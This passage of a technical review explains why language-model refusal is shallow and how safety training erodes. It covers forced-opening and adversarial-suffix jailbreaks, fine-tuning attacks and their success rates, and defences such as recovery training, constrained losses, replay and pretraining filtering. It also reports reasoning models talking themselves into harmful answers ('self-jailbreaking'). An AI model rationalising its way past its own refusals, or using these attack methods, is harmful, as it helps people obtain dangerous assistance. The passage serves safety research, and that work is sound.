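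The assistant fails on 1.4% of direct requests, but on 70% of requests where an attacker supplies the opening of its reply. More training of the same kind wouldn't close this gap. If the probability of refusing rose to 0.998, failures on direct requests would drop to 0.14%, and an ordinary safety test would show a tenfold improvement, but the failure rate with a supplied opening would still be 70%.

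An attacker who cannot force the opening words of an answer can still succeed by trying repeatedly. Fifty independent tries at the original assistant give about a 51% chance of at least one harmful answer.

In this example, all of the KL divergence is at the first token. If that token is a choice between refusing and answering, and the base model refuses 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.98 log(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.90), or about 2.2. Llama 2 is less extreme. Its attack success rate rises gradually with the length of the forced opening and is still well below 100% after forty tokens.

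### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that refusal is shallow because models get little practice in recovering from a harmful opening. SFT data lacks examples of recovery, because nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to help with something harmful and then breaks off to refuse. In RL, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, its own answers rarely start harmfully, so it gets almost no practice there either.

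The gradient also helps explain why refusal learned late can be shallow. For the next token r of a refusal, the gradient given earlier was g = Wp − w_r. When the model already gives r nearly all the probability, Wp is almost equal to w_r, so the gradient is close to zero. Lyu, Cai and colleagues argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) that this usually happens in the later part of a refusal. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token in a given refusal rose sharply after the first few positions. The same happened in harmful answers, which is why a forced opening is so effective.

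Lyu and colleagues prove that SFT and DPO updates concentrate on early tokens if the base model is nearly certain of the later ones. In real models, the measured probabilities of later tokens level off at only around 0.5, and a token with probability 0.5 still gets roughly half as large an update as one with probability near zero. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, and the effect should be weaker in practice.

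Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar result for training that minimises expected harm while penalising distance from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Position t contributes

Gₜ = E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎) ) ]

to the gradient of expected harm, where the covariance is taken over the possible choices of token yₜ. If the opening already settles whether the answer will be harmful, hₜ is the same for every choice of yₜ. The covariance is then zero, and later tokens get no push from the harm term at all. Longer training or better optimisation would make no difference. An opening rarely settles the matter completely, but a weaker form of the result covers that case: the less a token affects the expected harm, the smaller its gradient can be.

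### Two remedies for shallow refusal

If models never practise recovery, developers can make them practise it. Qi and colleagues took a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained the model to raise

log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎),

where h₍≤k₎ is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, and the model had to turn to a refusal in mid-answer. They used 256 such triples, mixed with harmless requests to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The training started from the finished Llama 2 chat model, because Meta's own pipeline isn't public.

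| Attack on the Llama 2 7B chat model | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

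The score on one test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code barely changed. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, as expected if refusal had become deeper.

The toy example shows why even a modest tendency to recover can matter. Suppose the assistant now has a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the 40 tokens after a forced opening. The chance that it never switches is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the rate of harmful answers falls from 70% to 9%. Young shows how training could produce such a tendency. If an extra penalty of strength μ punishes failure to recover, the best chance of recovering at a token is

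σ( log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + μ ),

where p₀ is the base model's chance. With p₀ at 0.1% and μ at 4, the result is about 5%.

Recovery training has limits, though. It improves resistance to adversarial suffixes much less than resistance to forced openings, which closely resemble the training. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Lyu and colleagues found that it learned to recover mainly from harmful text at the start of an answer. They gave the Llama 2 chat model three kinds of further training, then placed harmful text either at the start of its answer or partway through a refusal. The ranges below cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

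| Further training | Success, harm at the start (%) | Success, harm partway through a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84 | 77–86 |
| Recovery from harm at the start | 4–21 | 18–34 |
| Recovery from harm at varied positions | 7–21 | 3–6 |

A model trained to recover at varied positions did better overall and only slightly worse against forced openings, so the number of protected tokens doesn't fully explain how well a model resists jailbreaks.

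The other remedy in Qi and colleagues' paper protects the first tokens during later fine-tuning. It replaces the usual loss with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log[ π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ] ),

where π_θ is the model in training and π_aligned is a frozen copy of the assistant. The gradient at each token equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient times a weight. That weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token more likely than the frozen copy does. The constant βₜ sets how fast it shrinks. Qi and colleagues used values of up to 2 for the first five tokens and 0.1 after that. If the new model makes a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 where β is 2 and about 0.89 where β is 0.1. Training can thus change the body of an answer freely but can hardly change how it opens.

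After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this loss, Llama 2's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss. Gemma's rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Some more sophisticated fine-tuning attacks raised Llama 2's rate to between 8% and 11%. Llama 2 also learned slightly less from harmless data with this loss, scoring 37.4% on a school mathematics test, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary loss. The method protects a provider's fine-tuning service, but not a model whose weights are public, because an attacker with the weights can choose the loss.

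This remedy preserved most refusals by limiting changes in just about five tokens, which is some of the best evidence for the diagnosis.

### Late, narrow or badly aimed?

Learning refusal late isn't enough to make it shallow. Qi and colleagues added their recovery examples after Meta had finished every other stage of training, and this later safety training made refusal deeper.

Other methods that act late have similar effects. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before it commits to an answer. The changes from safety training then spread over the assessment and peak near the decision. On most of the base models tested, the fine-tuning method in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) loses less safety under forced openings than plain SFT. But results vary by model. A method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of forced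 openings from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but the rate for Llama 3 8B stayed above 83%.

If narrow data is the cause, changing the kind of example should help more than adding more of the same kind. Recovery examples fit that prediction, since 256 of them had a large effect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also fits it, since attack success fell sharply once SFT included safety examples but fell only modestly further when their share rose beyond 5%. Preference data may be narrow in a similar way. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), which is separate from the work on the first few tokens, found that most of what distinguishes preferred answers often sits in their early tokens.

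The training objective also matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models at the same point in the pipeline in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on answers that reason about safety first, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no frozen copy of the model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Attack success, StrongREJECT (%) | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
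|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| Plain SFT | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| SFT with safety reasoning | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |

With timing held fixed, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT still varied from 1% to 34% across training methods. Plain SFT also had the highest over-refusal, so its weakness didn't come from being more helpful. ORPO's advantage contrasts with the small DPO experiment by Meade and colleagues, which found no benefit, and perhaps supports their suspicion that their model was too small. But ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a different set of 11,179 examples for it, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. They also didn't test forced openings, so the differences in robustness in the table aren't direct evidence of differences in depth.

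The most useful evidence on timing comes from *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which varied early and late safety training separately. The researchers trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested a habit they call safety reflection, in which the model writes a verdict on the safety of each short passage after producing it and stops if the verdict is unsafe. They put these verdicts into the pretraining data, the SFT data, both or neither. Then they forced the model to begin a harmful answer.

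| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in SFT | Unsafe answers after a forced opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2 |
| Yes | No | 65.5 |
| No | Yes | 17.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5 |

Early training alone did not help here, apparently because SFT without reflections replaced the habit before it could help. Late training alone removed most of the weakness, which a pure timing explanation wouldn't predict. SafeLM, a public model of the same size with filtered and rewritten pretraining data, also stayed vulnerable to forced openings.

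In the same experiment, Li and colleagues included recovery examples in their SFT data, following Qi and colleagues' recipe, but the model without reflections still gave unsafe answers 64% of the time. The examples may have been too small a share of the data, or the model may have been too small to learn much from them. Recovery examples that work in a dedicated final round of training may not work when they are a small part of a larger dataset.

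The order of training could still matter because it affects what a model does by default. If safety training does not change how a model produces the later tokens of an answer, earlier training determines them, and most models will continue a harmful answer. A model that had learned in pretraining to check its own text would have a safer default, and the drop from 17.7% to 7.5% is consistent with this. The drop could also simply reflect far more practice, since the model was trained on reflections throughout 100 billion tokens of pretraining.

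Separating the two would require the comparison described earlier, in which two models see the same examples in a different order. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by varying when safety interventions start within pretraining. It found that the earliest start isn't always the best, but the models that started earlier also saw more safety data.

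## How later training erodes earlier safety training

A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies this idea to refusal by treating safety training as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the loss on the customer's data alone, so the loss on the safety data can rise. This order is common because developers do safety training before release, and third parties then fine-tune the released models.

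Fine-tuning is also cheap enough to allow the direct test of order described earlier.

### The same data in two orders

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, ran this test on the base version of Llama 2 7B. Their three safety tasks were BBQ (multiple-choice questions that expose social bias), ToxiGenQA (judging whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic) and SaFeRDialogues (replying gracefully after a conversation has gone wrong). The three capability tasks were ARC (school science questions) and two sets of common-sense questions, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. They trained the model on one task of each kind, in both orders, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

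If θ_A is the model after task A and θ_AB is the same model after further training on task B, then

Forgetting of A = Acc_A(θ_A) − Acc_A(θ_AB),

where Acc_A is accuracy on task A. Take BBQ and ARC. After training on BBQ, the model answered 98.0% of the bias questions correctly. Training on ARC then cut this to 54.6%, so the forgetting was 43.45 points. In the opposite order, accuracy on ARC fell by only 1.02 points after training on BBQ.

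| Order | Final accuracy on BBQ (%) | Final accuracy on ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, then ARC | 54.6 | 77.6 |
| ARC, then BBQ | 97.7 | 76.2 |

Both final models had trained on the same examples, but the one that trained on the safety task last scored 43 points better on bias and less than 1.5 points worse on science.

The safety task suffered more in all nine pairings, though by very different amounts.

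| Safety task | Capability task | Forgetting of the safety task when it comes first (points) | Forgetting of the capability task when it comes first (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| BBQ | ARC | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
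| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 4.4 | −1.0 |

The average losses are 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks, but three pairings account for about 80% of the total safety loss. The two tasks in each of these pairings share an answer format. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA are all answered with a letter, while ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 both have two possible answers. Ung and colleagues suggest that a shared format may help a model retain its capability tasks. In their results, however, shared formats were associated with greater safety loss, and the largest capability loss also came from a pair with a shared format.

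Because the two datasets share a format, training on ARC could have taught the model to always pick a definite answer. ARC questions always have one, but some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the correct choice is then to say so. If half the BBQ test questions were unanswerable, as in the training data, a model that stopped choosing "can't answer" but got everything else right would score about 50%, close to the 54.6% observed. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the model changed much less than it would have by losing its understanding of bias.

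The experiment shows that order can have a very large effect on safety-related training, even with the same data. But its tasks measure bias and toxicity, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and BBQ is partly a test of reasoning. None of them measures refusal or resistance to jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for refusal.

Forgetting can also differ between demographic groups, which average accuracy doesn't show. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting for a group g as the forgetting on questions about that group minus the overall forgetting. The largest value was 10.09 points, for statements about Muslims when a model was trained on ToxiGenQA and then on CommonsenseQA 2.0. Accuracy on those statements fell by about 48 points, compared with 38 overall. Statements about Muslims also had the largest loss after each of the three capability tasks,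 and statements about Jewish and Native American people were repeatedly among the five worst affected of 13 groups. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were consistently among the worst affected.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) is more relevant to jailbreaks because it measures answers to harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned finished Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B assistants on code, German summarisation and science questions, in all six possible orders. Without added safety data, both models ended with a higher attack success rate than they started with. Much of the variation between orders depended on which task came last. Safety training always came before these tasks, so the experiment shows that the order of harmless tasks matters, but it doesn't show what would happen if safety training came after them.

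### Curvature and distance

Why would one task be easier to undo than another? Ung and colleagues offer an explanation based on the shape of the loss. When training on task A ends near a minimum of its loss L_A, the slope there is close to zero, so the effect of a later change Δθ in the weights depends mainly on the curvature:

L_A(θ_AB) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖².

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_A. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Doubling λ_max doubles the upper bound on the loss, and doubling the distance the weights move quadruples it.

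Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended in much sharper minima than training on the capability tasks did. Training on SaFeRDialogues ended in a flatter minimum, and the model forgot that task least. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, but this figure is based on only six tasks, with each task's Hessian estimated from 50 examples. As expected, a higher learning rate on the second task led to more forgetting because it made the updates larger. A higher learning rate on the first task reduced forgetting for two of the three safety tasks but increased it for ToxiGenQA.

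The bound is an upper limit on the harm from later training. The actual harm also depends on the direction in which the weights move, so a large change in a flat direction could do much less harm than a small change in a steep one. The bound also makes no distinction between safety and other skills. If curvature is the cause, a developer could make refusal more durable by training towards a flatter minimum, without moving refusal training to another stage.

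### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation, based on the amount of data, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They expect both resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, in which a model returns to that behaviour faster the further training has moved it away.

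The theory relies on the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so lowering the training loss also shortens the compressed data. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible responses and assume that a larger model can capture a deeper part of the tree. They also assume that the datasets are independent and that response probabilities in every dataset follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters.

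Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of later fine-tuning data. Define k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the main theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

As the later data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data therefore changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant. If D₂ is the safety data in SFT, k would be roughly 3,000 for Olmo 3 Think. Intuitively, the combined model already fits the larger dataset almost as well as it can, so a small addition barely affects that fit. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

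The theorem has a serious gap as an account of training order because it assumes a model trained on D₁, D₂ and D₃ together. Its result concerns the relative amounts of data and would be the same whether the alignment data came first, last or in the middle. The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but they interpret the rise in the theorem as a loss.

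To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved three successive checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints' answers may also be more predictable, which would lower the loss without any pull towards pretraining.

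To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but became less safe than the others after the unsafe training. Their scores dropped quickly and then levelled off. The drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews, and when the negative data came first. Elasticity is therefore a claim about fine-tuning in general.

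Training on unsafe answers pushes a model directly towards unsafe behaviour, though, so a fall in the safety score doesn't show that the model is returning to its pretrained state. A better test would use harmless later data and measure the model's distance from the base model. Data volume also can't explain the results of Ung and colleagues. In the BBQ and ARC pairing, both tasks had about 2,240 training examples, yet one order caused a loss more than 40 times as large as the other.

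### Which later data does the damage

Harmless datasets differ considerably in how much they weaken refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and each LoRA run used 1,600 examples from one of five datasets. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions, meaning that the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

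Three of the datasets contain general instructions with helpful answers. Across the seven models in the main experiment, with three seeds each, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. The other two datasets each cover a single kind of task, school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They mostly had little effect on refusal, except that GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

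General instruction data may erode safety training more than a narrow mathematics dataset does because it more closely resembles the situations in which a model has to refuse. It contains requests in many forms, all answered helpfully. Training on mathematics alone would probably do less to change how the model opens an answer to a harmful request. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the effect of shared formats in the experiments of Ung and colleagues.

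Training on task data isn't reliably safe, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, while Cao and colleagues found harmful compliance of at most 1.4% after training the same model on either of their task datasets. Differences in the training recipe or the test requests could explain these different results. Cao and colleagues also trained with three random seeds for each model and dataset, and the results typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26, so a developer who tests only one fine-tuned model may get a misleading result.

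Updating all the weights also eroded safety more than LoRA did. After training on the same three instruction datasets, the two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, complied with between 41% and 84% of harmful requests.

### The training objective

A developer who can't change the data or the order of training can still change the loss. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on four kinds of harmless task, with training budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The first three were SFT, DPO and ORPO, the preference method that did well in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. The fourth penalises drift from the original model. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, attaches a control token to each request. The sixth, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will link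 such behaviour to the request and not show it otherwise.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the objectives gave similar robustness at up to 50,000 tokens, but that SFT and DPO were clearly more vulnerable than ORPO by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the GSM8K problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. Inoculation prompting looks better overall on these figures, since the model solved many more problems and the attack success rate was only 0.6 points higher.

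The results are weaker when averaged over all budgets. On the engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks, every objective ended up between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly 2 points. Only GSM8K showed a clear spread, from 6.8% for ORPO to 11.5% for the drift penalty. SFT was second best there at 8.5%, which doesn't fit the claim that ordinary fine-tuning is consistently among the worst choices. Averaging over budgets may hide a gap that opens only late in training, but the clearest growth curves are for a single role-play attack.

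ORPO may also have had an unfair advantage over SFT, because Vennemeyer and colleagues gave it pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which SFT did not get. But DPO also received unsafe answers as rejected examples and did worse than ORPO, so the extra information can't fully explain ORPO's results. All the experiments used LoRA, and 800,000 tokens is far fewer than the 45 billion in the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think. The experiments are therefore more informative about a customer's fine-tuning than about a developer's own later training stages.

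### Recognising harm without refusing

Forgetting could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but no longer acts on the distinction. Refusal rates look the same in both cases.

Cao and colleagues separated the two with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They fitted the probes on each original chat model and then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. Their measure of separation is

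d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation.

Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the original, so a value of 1 means d′ has not changed. It was measured at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's answer. The second token belongs to the fixed text that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

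At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, median retention was 0.87 in models whose refusal had survived and 0.38 in those whose refusal had weakened. The activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and had moved furthest for the requests that the model went on to answer. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps.

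Fine-tuning trains the model to produce an answer at that point, so some change there is unsurprising. Cao and colleagues therefore ran a control with a probe for the length of the request. This probe's retention also fell, to 0.72 where refusal survived and 0.58 where refusal weakened, but it tracked refusal much less closely than the harmfulness probe's retention did.

A probe shows what information is present in the activations, but the model may not use that information. Still, the results make it unlikely that these models had forgotten which requests are harmful. The change seems to occur after the model recognises a harmful request and before it starts to answer, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the geometry of the model's weights to argue, similarly, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a route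 on the output side that turns safety information into a refusal. If the information survives, restoring refusal should be easier than teaching it from scratch.

### Self-jailbreaking

The effect is more visible in models that write out their reasoning. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied openly released models whose developers had trained them to reason about subjects such as mathematics or code. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95%. Both measurements used the same low threshold, which counted an answer as harmful if it gave even vague guidance.

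The requests contained no jailbreak attempt, but the models often came up with their own reasons to comply. When asked how to steal card details from a shop's customers, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Others decided that a request was hypothetical, educational or meant for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

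These excuses don't seem to be copied from the training data. One of the models, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found that none of them contained the common phrases, such as "maybe the user". The effect appeared in models trained with SFT, RL or both, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

When asked directly, the models still classified between 95% and 99% of the requests as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they also described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning before finding a way around the problem.

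To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach stopped the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 at a self-jailbreaking sentence and made it rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. They compared how each version changed the model's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed each score by 0.2 or less. Shifting the activations back towards greater perceived harmfulness also restored refusals. The excuses therefore seem to contribute to the harmful answers rather than just describe a decision the model has already made.

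Reasoning training had also made s1.1 more compliant before it wrote any reasoning. So the later training seems to make the model more likely to comply from the start, and also to let it produce reasoning that overcomes any remaining tendency to refuse. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights, and found rises of only 2 to 9 points. The much larger rises here suggest that the training matters more than the presence of reasoning, though the models and tests differ.

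### Restoring safety with a little data

Replay, the standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting, retrains the model on some of its old data. After the safety and capability tasks, Ung and colleagues added a third training stage on part of the original safety data. As little as 5% of that data, or about 110 examples for BBQ, nearly restored the original accuracy, with a small loss on the capability task. Using more data helped little.

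Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1 with 50 safety examples mixed into its reasoning training. In each example, a model reasons about a harmful request before declining it.

| Test | Attack success, s1.1 (%) | Attack success, with 50 safety examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2 | 4.9 |
| StrongREJECT, requests in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 |
| StrongREJECT, forced opening | 92.1 | 14.6 |
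| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 |

Scores on mathematics and science tests didn't fall. About 37% of the safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model declined anyway. A version of Llama 3 8B improved by a similar amount. Using all 1,000 examples in the safety dataset instead of 50 lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on that model only from 24.6% to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety data needs to include jailbreak attempts as well as plain harmful requests, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the kind of example matters more than the number.

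This may help explain why Olmo 3 Think didn't lose its refusals in the same way. About 4% of the prompts in its SFT data are safety examples with reasoning, close to the roughly 5% in Yong and Bach's mix. Including safety data in the later training can evidently prevent much of the damage, so a developer may not need a separate safety stage at the end.

Too much safety data during fine-tuning can raise over-refusal, however, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured this cost for two forms of replay. For every 5,000 task examples they added 500 safety examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The full loss was

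L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_match.

L_answers trains the model on the supplied answers, as in SFT. L_match penalises differences between the model's raw output scores and the original assistant's on the same text. Setting α or β to zero isolates the effect of the other term.

On Mistral, training on the supplied answers lowered the attack success rate to an average of 51.1 points below the original assistant's, but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points on a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Matching the original model's outputs lowered the attack success rate by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Using both terms led to less over-refusal than using the supplied answers alone, but also a smaller drop in attack success. Scores on the downstream tasks hardly differed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in over-refusal.

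The large gain from supplied answers was possible only because the original Mistral model complied with at least half of the harmful requests. Matching the original model's outputs mostly preserves its behavior, including its failures. Relative to the original assistant, both methods added about one point of over-refusal for each point of attack success they removed. Matching seems to cause less over-refusal mainly because it changes the model less, so it is the better choice for a provider that is satisfied with the original model's refusals and wants to keep them through a customer's fine-tuning.

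## Putting safety data into pretraining, and when

Replay adds safety data late, to protect refusals that a model has already learned. A developer can also change the text that the model learns from in pretraining. The main options are:

- removing harmful text, so that the model never learns what it contains
- rewriting harmful text with added context, so that the model learns the facts together with the reasons for caution
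- adding refusals, so that the model has seen many harmful requests declined before instruction tuning begins
- tagging harmful text with a special marker, so that the model learns to tell it apart from other text.

The argument for shallow refusal starts from the premise that pretraining gives a model harmful abilities. Removing harmful data from pretraining is meant to keep the model from gaining them. The other options leave the model with some of these abilities and are meant to change what it does by default when an input falls outside its later safety training.

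### Removing harmful text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They measured the models' knowledge of this biology with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

Their filter first passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which is about 92% of documents. A small classifier then checks the remaining 8% and removes those it classifies as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged.

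O'Brien and colleagues then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On a harder version of the biology test, in which the model can't compare the answer options, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

The filtered models also still showed substantial resistance after about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology text. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the strongest such method tested, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. An attacker has to teach a filtered model knowledge it never had, which is harder than restoring knowledge that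 a model has only learned to suppress.

The filtered models still did well on the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a late-stage method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. The fine-tuning data amounted to only about 0.06% of the pretraining data, so an attacker with more of it might get further. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be the attacker's main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

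They also added documents with false biology near the end of pretraining, to misinform the models as well as keep them ignorant. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

These models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment measured their knowledge, not whether they refused requests. A model without the knowledge might still comply with a harmful request but give a wrong answer.

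Filtering is harder when a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and a model that is very good at coding can probably work out much of what was removed.

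The Kimi case doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so removing material from the new training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot also removed cyber material from the RL environments, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

### Rewriting and refusals

Removing harmful text may even backfire if the aim is to teach a model to refuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They used a Llama model to rewrite documents that scored 1 to 3, making them safer and more educational. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant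 declines a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education. The rewritten documents alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

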